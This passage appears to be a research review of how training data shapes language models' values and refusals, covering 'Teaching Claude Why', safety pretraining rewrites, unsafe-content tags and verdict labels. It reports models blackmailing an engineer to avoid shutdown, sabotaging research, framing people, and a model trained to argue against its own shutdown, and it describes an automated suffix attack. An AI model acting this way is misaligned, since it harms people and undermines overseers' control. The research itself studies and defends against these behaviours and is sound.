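The documents about animals never mentioned compassion towards people, but a model trained on them also scored higher on a short test of compassion towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density that the researchers had produced in the same way. Some answers in the human test were barely coherent, so small differences in its scores are hard to interpret. On ANIMA, the two models scored 55.7% and 44.8%. Before this training, the base model had scored about 10%, so most of the improvement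 came from learning to answer questions at all, and about 11 points came from the subject of the documents.

### How much compassion survived later training

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies of the assistant on ordinary example conversations unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the copy trained on documents had fallen from 76.8% to 47.9%, compared with 41.7% for the copy trained on answers. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the advantage had disappeared. The score of the copy trained on answers rose by 11 points during this training, even though the conversations contained nothing about animals, so ANIMA must partly measure how well a model answers questions in general.

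The topic of the later training examples seems to matter. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama base model that had already trained on 3,000 compassion documents. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarising, and another on 5,000 examples of coding. All the later training was in English. The table gives the copies' scores on a newer version of ANIMA.

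| Later training | English questions | Questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 48.6% |

In one question, a farmer considers culling wild horses that are trampling the pasture. The model trained on helpfulness covered permits and costs per head. The model trained on coding also recommended culling as the quickest method, but it discussed whether the horses would die humanely and suggested fertility control and adoption.

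A second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is trained to favour those that a reward model rates highly. Scores on the English questions fell to 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training, with only 1,500 prompts in each run. The two runs used different reward models, so the subject of the prompts may not explain the difference in scores.

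Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve giving opinions and advice, while coding uses largely separate parts of the network. Poorer reasoning after helpfulness training would explain their data about as well, and the helpfulness examples came from a dataset with known errors. ANIMA includes control questions, where the right answer is to withhold moral concern from things that can't plausibly suffer. The model trained on helpfulness got 22% of these right, compared with 56% before the training and 78% for the model trained on coding. Poorer reasoning would lower that score, but a loss of compassion wouldn't.

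The study also lacks a third subject, such as mathematics, to show whether helpfulness data are unusually harmful or coding data unusually harmless. The researchers didn't put an ordinary Llama model through the same later training either, so they can't say how much of the 65.2% came from the compassion documents. On a broader test of moral reasoning in English, the coding model led by 25.5 points in one run but by only 2.8 in another that included two more languages, which casts doubt on the larger figure.

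### Examples with fuller reasons

The best-known evidence that reasons matter comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests that tempt them to. In one test, the model works as an email agent, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across three such tests, by blackmailing the engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

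The researchers first tried chat training, using transcripts of an assistant responding to a user or carrying out a task. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations much like the tests and selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these 30 million tokens cut the misconduct rate from 22% to 15%, a small improvement for so many examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situations.

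They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, which they deleted before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The resulting transcripts contained more discussion of the assistant's ethical obligations, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The result was similar when every set had exactly 8,000 transcripts. Increasing the better set to 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

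This comparison is between less and more detailed reasoning, since even the plainer set includes some reasons. In one sample from that set, the assistant refuses to sabotage a competitor because that "would compromise my integrity". The instruction also named particular values, such as transparency and deference to humans, so the better transcripts may have taught different values as well as fuller reasons.

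In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one transcript, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the grid without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to recognise the tests.

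Claude wrote this advice in stages. It produced a scenario and revised the user's question, then drafted a reply with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Finally, it reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply. Without the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. Skipping the revision of the user's question left the rate at 2%.

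Training on the drafts helped little, even though they were already thoughtful answers from a capable model. This suggests that the quality of the reasoning matters a great deal, though the rewrite may also have changed what the assistant recommended. Kutasov and colleagues did not train on rewritten answers with the reasons removed, which would have separated the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the recommendations.

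### Documents and stories about Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* also covers document training. The researchers trained a base model on synthetic pages about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably, then used a small set of general transcripts to turn it into an assistant. A large collection of these pages and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These percentages measure only blackmail, so they can't be compared directly with the 22% and 3% from chat training.

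The most useful documents imitated ordinary web pages, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution as a student might write about a country's constitution. The researchers asked for a range of tones, including critical ones. They think the model learns more from discussion of a principle than from a bare instruction to follow it, which gives some support to the idea that arguments on the web could teach values. They also converted documents into chats, and models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats.

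In the stories, a narrator can explain why the character acts. Adding about 12,000 of them reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many showed the character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and none was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether those details were necessary or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked. They didn't compare the stories with versions that had the same events but no inner reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasons in particular.

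The improvement from documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. Unrelated training is a harder test. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried it on two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other researchers had trained both to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, which made them less likely to harm people to preserve themselves. At its worst point during further training on ordinary examples, the version trained only on chats had lost 88% of that improvement, compared with 39% for the version trained on documents first. Each figure comes from a single run. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the less hopeful result that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning.

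Anthropic developed these methods and tested them on its own models with its own assessments. The main tests cover three kinds of misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might still act harmfully in situations they haven't tried.

A team at Google DeepMind provides some outside support. It adapted both kinds of training, on chats and on documents, for Gemini 3 Flash. The documents included invented Reddit threads about Gemini showing good traits. Chat training improved results on all four of the team's alignment tests. Training on documents improved results on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's abilities. The team advises planning how each document will convey why an action shows the trait, for example by having somebody quote Gemini's explanation, but it did not test this advice separately.

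The team also found that a model can learn the wrong lesson from a sensible pattern when it is too common. After training on many examples of asking for clarification, one model asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". In many early documents, a character criticised Gemini and then realised that Gemini had been right. The team suspects that this confused the model about which behaviour was good.

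### A sentence that wasn't a reason

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested the idea behind *Teaching Claude Why* on a much simpler habit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose final answers were in a box. The model then boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. When every training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. It stayed as high when they excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so the model had learned the habit without direct training to produce the box.

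De la Fuente and Conmy then replaced the sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes. The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to other questions. Across the several irrelevant sentences they tried, the rate ranged from 21.5% to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for the effect. The gain from these sentences was between 13% and 62% of the gain from the stated reason. The "reason" is also only a statement of policy, since it doesn't explain why anyone would want a box.

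In a second test with fuller reasons, the researchers trained a similar model on three versions of advice about food, pets and pests. The first gave a moral reason for sparing animals, the second made that reason more explicit, and the third kept the practical recommendation but replaced the moral reason with ordinary ones. On 200 new prompts, the first two versions led the model to express more concern for animals than the third did, without bringing animals into answers about coding. However, the judge scored expressions of concern, which the researchers had removed from the third version.

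*Assert, don't describe* makes the same kind of contrast, between cruelty and contamination risk. Both experiments compare moral reasons with practical ones. Neither compares a judgment that gives reasons with one that doesn't, and the Anthropic work comes closest to doing so.

### From synthetic advice to forum replies

The advice transcripts resemble threads on r/AmItheAsshole, where commenters usually give reasons for their verdicts. Training Claude on advice improved its own conduct, which suggests that learning to judge other people's situations can help a model act well itself. If that also happens in pretraining, a model might learn more from a comment that explains its verdict than from the label "YTA" alone, and more from the teacher's reply than from "Disgusting".

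There are good reasons to doubt the effect would be as large. Claude's unrewritten drafts barely helped, and most forum replies are less careful than those drafts. In the counts of counterspeech on YouTube and Twitter, hostile language was far more common than facts, and moderators' notices usually cite a rule without justifying it. A forum reply also comes from one speaker among many, while every example in chat training shows the assistant how it should speak. Developers could have a model rewrite harmful pages as moral lessons, but a model would again be writing the reasons.

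None of these studies used natural forum replies, so the claim that reasoned condemnation teaches more is an inference. To test it, researchers could collect real condemnations of the same kinds of post, some with reasons and some without, and train models on each set. They would need to add irrelevant sentences to the condemnations without reasons until the lengths matched, and the experiment with boxed answers shows why. They would also need to measure both the models' verdicts on unfamiliar kinds of wrongdoing and their refusals of harmful requests, since a model could learn to sound more indignant without changing what it helps with.

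Stated reasons may also strengthen unwanted lessons. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against being shut down, and it did so most strongly when the training answers explained in the first person why its survival mattered. In the hostel thread, one user excuses the man on the grounds that his shop had been broken into the week before. If explanations help a model apply a judgment to new cases, it could apply a well-argued excuse as broadly as a well-argued rebuttal.

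## Rewriting harmful pages as warnings, refusals and moral lessons

Deleting a harmful page from the training data also deletes any objections on it, but a page that is kept may not contain any. A developer can address both problems by having a language model write the objection. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite harmful web pages on a large scale as explanations, refusals and moral lessons, then pretrained small models on the results. Their experiments provide causal evidence about how this training affects refusals of harmful requests, but all of the reactions were written by a language model rather than by people.

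### Scoring the pages

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages from FineWeb, the filtered web corpus, for how unsafe they were. A page gets the highest score that anything in it deserves:

| Score | Typical content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a passing mention of alcohol |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, a brief mention of a controversial subject |
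| 3 | Insults to a social group, moderate violence, a brief mention of a crime or weapon |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of violence or self-harm |
| 5 | Threats, calls to act against a group, instructions for illegal acts |

Two cheaper classifiers then scored the rest of the corpus. One was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that used the same instructions, and the other was a much smaller model trained on examples that GPT-4o-mini had scored. The researchers took the higher of the two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. As a result, many pages that GPT-4o-mini considered perfectly safe received a score above 0. Some of the models they tried and rejected were worse, including one that gave a page of Christmas worksheets for small children a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

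The scale measures how suitable a page is for a general audience, not whether it promotes harm. A newspaper report that condemns an arson attack could score 3 because it mentions a crime, the same score as a page of ethnic stereotypes.

### What happens to a harmful page

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. It was instructed to keep each page's ideas, explain why anything sensitive was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. It wrote as if for middle-school students, in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. The rewrites came to more than 100 billion tokens.

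The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and another refuses it. The refusal had to acknowledge the request without judging the person, briefly explain the problem and, where appropriate, suggest something better to do. To add variety, the researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher.

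The Llama model then turned these conversations into articles like those on an educational website or an ethics blog. The articles describe the moral principle in the third person and leave out the conversation. The researchers call them moral education data.

The man's post in the hostel thread could take either route, depending on how much of it he wrote. All the text in this table is invented.

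| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Milder page, score 3 | "The families in the new hostel are vermin." |
| Rewritten as a parent talking to a child | "Some people call the families in the hostel vermin, which is a word for pests. Talking about people that way makes it easier to be cruel to them." |
| Worse page, score 5 | "The families in the new hostel are vermin. Somebody should smash their windows." |
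| Refusal made from the worse page | A shopkeeper asks a librarian to help him write a post urging people to smash the hostel's windows. She says she can see that the hostel worries him, but she can't help with this because the families could get hurt. She offers to help him write to the council. |
| Moral lesson made from the refusal | Under the heading "Disagreeing without threats", an article explains that urging people to damage a home frightens everyone who lives there, and that people with concerns can raise them at a public meeting. |

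The librarian is much gentler than most people who answer hateful posts. Even the teacher in the hostel thread told the man he should be ashamed of himself.

This process would probably remove her reply. The smaller classifier scores a long page in chunks and uses the highest score, so one call for violence could give the whole thread a 5. A refusal based on the thread would then replace the man's post, her rebuttal and the moderator's notice. If the thread had scored 3, the rewriting model might have kept her point that the police had recorded no rise in crime.

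The method also changes pages that were never hateful. One of the paper's examples is a catalogue page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The printed part of the conversation describes people hanging from trees, which the original page doesn't mention. It teaches that lynching was wrong but leaves out the city, the year and the fact that ordinary people bought pictures of it.

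The model left out even more under earlier instructions. When the researchers asked for a summary with context for sensitive themes, it often skipped important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best.

### Adding one kind of text at a time

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and some synthetic text. They then trained each model on a mix of ordinary example conversations and safety examples. The safety examples made up about a tenth of the mix and included refusals. Finally, they trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K contains nothing harmful, but earlier studies had found that training on harmless data can undo a model's refusals.

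The researchers then measured the attack success rate on harmful requests from four standard collections. A language model judged the replies, with instructions not to count an attack as successful if the answer was vague or only discussed the harmful behaviour. A reply that condemns the request and gives no help would therefore count as safe, even without a stock refusal phrase.

The table shows the rate after the mathematics training. Each row from the third onwards adds a kind of text to the row above.

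| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, unfiltered by score | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| With refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| With moral lessons | 23.0% | −2.1 points |

The first version of the paper says that moral lessons brought the largest gain, but its numbers contradict this. The text gives the final rate as 20.0%, while the chart shows 23.0%, and a second chart also gives 23.0% for the safety-pretrained model. Even a fall from 25.1% to 20.0% would be only 5.1 points, less than the 8.5 points from refusals. If the better-supported figure of 23.0% is correct, the fall was 2.1 points, and moral lessons made the smallest difference of the three.

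That doesn't mean they teach the least. The researchers added them last, when the model had already learned from refusals based on the same harmful pages, so the lessons may have had little left to teach. If A is the attack success rate, the experiment measured

A(rewriting, refusals) − A(rewriting, refusals, lessons) = 2.1 points

To find out what the lessons teach on their own, researchers would also need

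A(rewriting) − A(rewriting, lessons)

which requires a model pretrained on lessons without refusals. For anyone interested in how people's reactions affect a model, this is the more useful comparison, because web text contains a great deal of moral commentary and comparatively few polite refusals of harmful requests.

Chance could also explain a difference of 2.1 points. If the four collections had 1,000 requests in total (an invented number) and the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points. Two models pretrained on the same data from different random starting points would also differ somewhat, and the paper reports no repeated pretraining runs that would show by how much.

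### The 8% headline

The paper's abstract reports that safety pretraining cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. The lower figure also depends on a special decoding method. The researchers inserted a tag into unsafe passages during pretraining, and the method discards possible continuations that seem likely to lead to that tag. With ordinary decoding, the rate was 23.0%.

The next table shows three stages of training. Its last column gives the share of the improvement from safety training that the mathematics problems undid:

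share undone = (rate after mathematics − rate after safety training) / (base model's rate − rate after safety training)

| Model | Base model | After safety training | After mathematics | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% | 88% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% | 79% |
| Safety pretraining with special decoding | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 72% |

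The chart gives 8.3% where the abstract gives 8.4%, a trivial difference. More seriously, the text calls the safety-pretrained models' increase after the mathematics training marginal, but the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0% with ordinary generation. The text also compares the ordinary base model's 44% with 11% for "our safety-pretrained model" without mentioning there that the 11% requires the special decoding and that the rate is 28.8% with ordinary generation.

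For all three models, training on mathematics problems undid most of the safety training and left the model about as safe as it had been after pretraining. The comparison is rough, because the base models had to continue harmful passages while the later models had to answer requests. But it suggests that safety pretraining helps mainly by giving the model a safer starting point. It makes later safety training only slightly harder to remove.

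That starting point is still valuable. Almost everyone who adapts an open model to a new task will train it on harmless data, and a model that complies with 23% of harmful requests afterwards is much better than one that complies with 39%, though neither rate is good. These models are also very small, and a larger one might keep more of its safety training.

The version that Maini and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, repeats the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% in its abstract. The abstract describes the tags, which steer the model as it writes, as one of the method's four steps, so the fall is a result for the whole method. The abstract gives no figure for the rewritten data alone, so the figure to use for that is the 23.0% in the first version's charts.

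### Why the safest pages gave the worst result

The model pretrained only on pages that scored 0 complied with more harmful requests than the one pretrained on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because the first model wasn't trained on unsafe text and so couldn't learn how to respond to it. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that models trained with some 4chan text were easier to correct.

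A brief mention of a crime or a controversial subject was enough to raise a page's score, so restricting the data to score 0 would also have removed most pages that reported on wrongdoing, argued about it or condemned it. The model may have done worse because it lacked the harmful text, people's reactions to that text, or both.

Researchers could use Mendu and colleagues' three classes to directly compare the effects of discussions of harm and examples of it. They could pretrain one model on safe pages only, a second on safe and topical pages, and a third on safe, topical and toxic pages, all with the same number of tokens. If the second model did as well as the third, the discussions would matter more than the examples.

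A general loss of ability doesn't explain the result. The model trained on the safest pages averaged 42.7% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on the original pages. But the difference in attack success is only five points and comes from one comparison, so the evidence against safe-only training is weaker than the paper's wording suggests.

O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats with good results, and they doubt that a model needs to be trained on precise scientific knowledge to be safe. Their results are compatible with the ones here, because a model can refuse to explain how to grow a virus without knowing how. But a corpus of only safe text doesn't guarantee safety. *Beyond Safe Data* argues that a model may combine pieces of harmless knowledge into unsafe behaviour.

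### Helpfulness and general ability

A model could lower its attack success rate by refusing everything, so the researchers also tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They used 300 harmless requests that sound harmful or touch on controversial subjects, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The results section of the paper's first version reports that safety pretraining did not make the model less helpful and may have made it more helpful, but its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". The effect seems to have been small either way.

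The added text had little effect on general ability. The model trained with rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9% on the nine tests, almost the same as the model trained on the original pages. Models of this size do poorly on some of these tests whatever their training data. On MMLU, all the models scored between 27% and 29%, barely better than guessing, so a small loss of knowledge would be hard to detect.

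### When to introduce the rewritten text

Parents and schools usually introduce subjects like war and racism after children have learned more basic things. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether a similar order helps a language model. The team overlaps with the one behind *Safety Pretraining* and used the same rewritten data and the same size of model. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The rewritten pages and refusals came in at different points, and any training before that used safe pages only:

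| Start of the rewritten data | Safe pages only | Mixture with rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | First 120 billion tokens | Last 480 billion tokens |
| 60% | First 360 billion tokens | Last 240 billion tokens |
| Never (safe-only) | 600 billion tokens | None |

The researchers tested the models straight after pretraining, after training on conversations and safety examples, and after one pass through the school mathematics problems. They also ran an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure". The paper plots the attack success rates but does not give the exact numbers, so the next table lists only the starting points that worked best.

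| Test | Best start with ordinary generation | Best start with special decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Automated attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

According to the abstract, introducing the data earlier generally makes models more robust. That is true of most results with the special decoding, where the model benefits from having longer to learn what the tag means. But with ordinary generation, which most people use, the best models were introduced to the data fairly early rather than from the first token, after some initial training on safe pages.

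Timing had little effect on helpfulness. On ordinary harmless requests, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often than the others. With the special decoding, the models that started earlier refused slightly more, but the answers they gave were more often helpful. General ability changed little, though the models that started earlier did slightly better on average.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish safe pages from unsafe ones. The classifiers did slightly better on models that had started earlier, and considerably better when the data included tags. This test measures how well a model recognizes harm, so it can't show by itself that the model will refuse more often. With ordinary generation, the models that separated the pages best did not behave best.

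Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before it can make good use of text about harm. If the text comes too early, the model might learn shallow rules, such as reacting to certain words. They present this as a hypothesis, and the study does not test it directly.

### Timing or amount

A model that starts at 20% also trains on more rewritten text than one that starts at 60%. If a fifth of the tokens in the later mixture were rewritten pages and refusals (an invented share), the models that start at 0%, 20% and 60% would train on 120, 96 and 48 billion such tokens, and the safe-only model would train on none.

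The researchers acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because more rewritten text did not always make a model safer. But the same pattern could appear even if timing made no difference. If safety improved with the first 96 billion tokens of rewritten text and then got worse, starting at 20% would give the best result simply because it supplied the right amount. Li and colleagues found a similar peak when they varied the share of 4chan text, although they were adding toxic text rather than removing it.

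In the existing study, every model that received rewritten text kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so recent exposure could account for much of the benefit. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same 100 billion tokens of rewritten text but vary whether it comes at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining, with safe pages the rest of the time. This would also show whether the effect of early moral lessons lasts through a long period without them.

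Such an experiment would take a lot of computing, since one pretraining run used 32 high-end graphics processors for six or seven days, or around 5,000 processor-hours. The error bands on the attack success rates come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't include the variation between repeated pretraining runs.

### What else differed between the models

Besides exposing the model to criticism of harm, the rewritten pages added clean, well-organised synthetic text, and Sam and colleagues credit the quality of that text for some of the small gains in general ability. Neither study included a model trained on harmless pages rewritten in the same way, such as a recipe turned into a conversation between a parent and a child. If such a model also complied with fewer harmful requests, the explanations of harm could not account for all of the reduction.

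The choice of rewriting model could also matter. The moral lessons came from the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant in Du and colleagues' test. Post-training had already taught it to be cautious, and its writing probably shows this even when describing history for schoolchildren. A new model pretrained on billions of tokens of such writing may pick up the assistant's manner along with the moral content, and so acquire some of the effects of the older model's post-training.

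To check this, researchers could have the same Llama model summarise the same harmful pages neutrally, then pretrain a model on the summaries. The summaries would match the rewritten pages in style and subject but wouldn't condemn anything or explain why it was wrong. Researchers could also compare several rewriting models, including one with no safety training.

The refusals raise a different problem because they closely resemble the test. Their instructions list kinds of harmful request, including hacking, fraud, disinformation and physical harm, and the benchmarks contain requests of the same sort. A model trained on many conversations in which somebody asks for such help and somebody else politely declines should be expected to refuse more often. That is useful to a developer who wants refusals, but it is weak evidence that the model understands why the requests are harmful. All the models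 were also trained on refusals during later safety training, so the pretraining refusals mainly provided more examples at an earlier stage.

The rewritten pages are better evidence on this point. They come from milder pages and mostly explain a subject rather than respond to a request for help. Adding them to the training data still lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points compared with safe-only training and by 5.2 points compared with the original pages. So the effect of commentary about harm on a model's judgments may extend to its refusals.

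None of these experiments measured moral judgment. The models might have become better at explaining why it is wrong to threaten a family, or they might only have learned to avoid certain subjects. The researchers could help distinguish the two by testing the models they have already trained on questions about unfamiliar wrongs, such as those in ETHICS.

No model learned from human objections to the same pages either. A fair comparison would pretrain one model on human-written threads that contain both a harmful post and a rebuttal, and another on machine-written versions of those threads at the same length. The machine-written versions would be politer and contain no slurs, while the human threads would keep the post, the anger it caused and the local facts that somebody used to answer it.

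## Inserting a safety judgment into the text itself

Rewriting a harmful page removes its original wording along with the harm. A developer can instead keep the page and insert a label marking it as harmful or harmless, so the model trains on both the text and a judgment of it. Experiments with such labels provide causal evidence, but the models are small, and the labels come from classifiers rather than people who reacted to the text.

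### Marking sentences as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to learn from offensive text without imitating it. They split documents from a large public corpus into sentences, scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on its score. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of this text, then gave the models the "good" marker before they generated anything.

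Bayes' rule shows why this works:

p(x | good) = p(good | x) · p(x) / p(good)

Suppose 2% of sentences are insults, and the classifier marks 5% of insults and 95% of all sentences as good. After the "good" marker, a well-fitted model will write an insult only about 0.1% of the time.

The average toxicity of the models' writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with the markers. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the models may still write insults that it misses. Deleting the most toxic documents also reduced toxicity, but training with the markers produced a less toxic and generally more capable model.

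Korbak and colleagues also trained models that used the markers for only the last half or last tenth of training. These models remained more toxic than one trained with markers throughout. But when another language model searched for prompts that would draw offensive replies from even the better models, it was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds.

Google used similar markers to reduce toxicity in its 2023 model PaLM 2, but only on part of the pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues describe the results as good, while *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, says Google gave too little detail about the method. Developers still put labels in front of training text for other purposes. For example, the developers of the model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) labeled each text with its type, language and source.

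### A tag scattered through unsafe text

Maini and colleagues used labels as well as rewritten data. They created a tag that warns of potentially unsafe content and inserted it at about 5% of positions, chosen at random, in unsafe passages. Safe text never contained the tag. They also tried 3% and 10%, but the models trained at 5% complied with the fewest harmful requests.

If every position in an unsafe passage has a 5% chance of a tag, a well-fitted model's prediction depends on how likely the passage is to be unsafe:

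p(tag next | text so far) = 0.05 · p(passage is unsafe | text so far)

The tag has a probability of 4% when the text so far makes it 80% likely that a passage is unsafe, and 0.1% when that likelihood is only 2%.

Maini and colleagues got their headline figure of 8% with a special decoding method that uses these probabilities. At each step, the method takes a set of possible continuations and computes how likely a tag is to follow each one. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and chooses the most likely continuations from the rest. If four continuations had tag probabilities of 4%, 3%, 0.2% and 0.1%, it would discard the first two. But it always discards half, so if all four were harmful, two harmful ones would remain. Sam and colleagues add that when a reply breaks off at a tag, a developer can show the user a standard refusal instead.

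Maini and colleagues argue that the tags need to be in the pretraining data. After two models were trained on school mathematics problems, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the one pretrained with tags and about 30% of the time against the one trained on tags only after pretraining. However, the 8% matches the result for their full method, which also included rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. The other model had ordinary pretraining, so the timing of the tags may explain only part of the difference.

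### A verdict after every passage

*Beyond Safe Data*, published in June 2026, introduces a more regular method called Safety Reflection Pretraining. The researchers split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, normally at the ends of sentences. A classifier with 600 million parameters labels each passage either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent", and the researchers insert the label right after the passage. After an "Unsafe" label, they also insert a marker that ends the text, to teach the model to stop there.

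Here is an invented page with its verdicts. Real passages would usually be longer.

| Text on the page | Inserted after it |
|---|---|
| The hostel on Mill Road opened in March. Twelve families live there, and the council is collecting winter coats for them. | Safe |
| You can leave coats at the library until Friday. Please wash them first. | Safe |

The researchers also add verdicts to the example conversations used in post-training. Each answer starts with a verdict on the user's request and has further verdicts throughout. The researchers hope the model will then write verdicts on its own answers and stop if they become harmful. Because each verdict comes after the passage it judges, the model may write up to 100 words of harmful advice before the verdict appears. A developer could address this by holding back each passage until its verdict is written.

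The accuracy of the verdicts depends on the classifier. On a set of standard tests, it correctly classified 96.4% of safe replies and 91.3% of unsafe ones. It was much too strict with requests, classifying only 62.6% of the safe ones as safe.

Cutting documents into passages can cause further errors. One sample document reports an old debate about war against Native Americans, in which one side claimed there was "no such thing as an Indian stealing a horse", burning a house or taking a scalp. The software cut this long sentence after the word "horse", so the next passage begins with burning and scalping but lacks the denial, and its label categorizes it as violent.

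### Why the position of the judgment matters

A language model predicts text in order, so the position of a label determines what the model practises. If x is a passage and v is a verdict on it, the loss is

−log p(v) − log p(x | v) when the verdict comes first

−log p(x) − log p(v | x) when the verdict comes last

Korbak and colleagues wanted the model to write text that fits a given label, which it learns to do when the verdict comes before the text. Putting the verdict after the text teaches the model to judge what is already written, which is closer to what it needs to do to check its own answers.

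In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared putting labels for a page's quality and subject before the text with putting them after it. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. To match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion tokens, a model needed 60 billion with detailed quality scores before the text and 80 billion with simple quality scores after it.

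Detailed scores placed at the end of a text brought almost no benefit, even though the model learned to predict them very accurately. Fan and colleagues suspect that it became too specialised in predicting scores. None of their labels concerned harm, but the results show that the same information can have different effects depending on whether it comes before or after a text. The results also suggest that learning to predict a simple verdict may be more useful than learning to predict a finely graded one.

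Randomly placed tags give a model less practice at judging text than regular verdicts, which require it to judge every passage, including the safe ones. A tag may come before the harmful words, in which case the model can't use those words to predict it. And since safe text has no tags, the first tag reveals that the passage is unsafe. If an unsafe passage of 200 tokens has ten tags, the model has to work out whether the text is harmful only until it reaches the first one.

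In Maini and colleagues' data, unsafe text continues after a tag, so a model that produces a tag has not learned to stop there. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, an unsafe verdict ends the text. This difference helps explain why the verdicts work with ordinary decoding, while the tags are much less useful without the special decoding method.

### MedSafetyWorld, an artificial test world

With real web text, it is hard to know whether a model learned a harmful behaviour from safe pages or from unsafe pages that a filter missed. The researchers behind *Beyond Safe Data* therefore built an artificial world, MedSafetyWorld, in which 10,000 invented drugs lead to 1,500 invented health outcomes, either alone or in pairs. Some of the outcomes are dangerous. The training text contains four main kinds of statement:

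| Direction | Safe outcome | Dangerous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A lowers blood pressure. | Drug B causes heart failure. |
| From outcome to drug | To lower blood pressure, use drug A. | To cause heart failure, use drug B. |

Only statements that lead from a dangerous outcome to a drug count as harmful, because they would help someone who wanted to hurt another person. Statements that lead from a drug to a dangerous outcome count as harmless, since people need to know about side effects.

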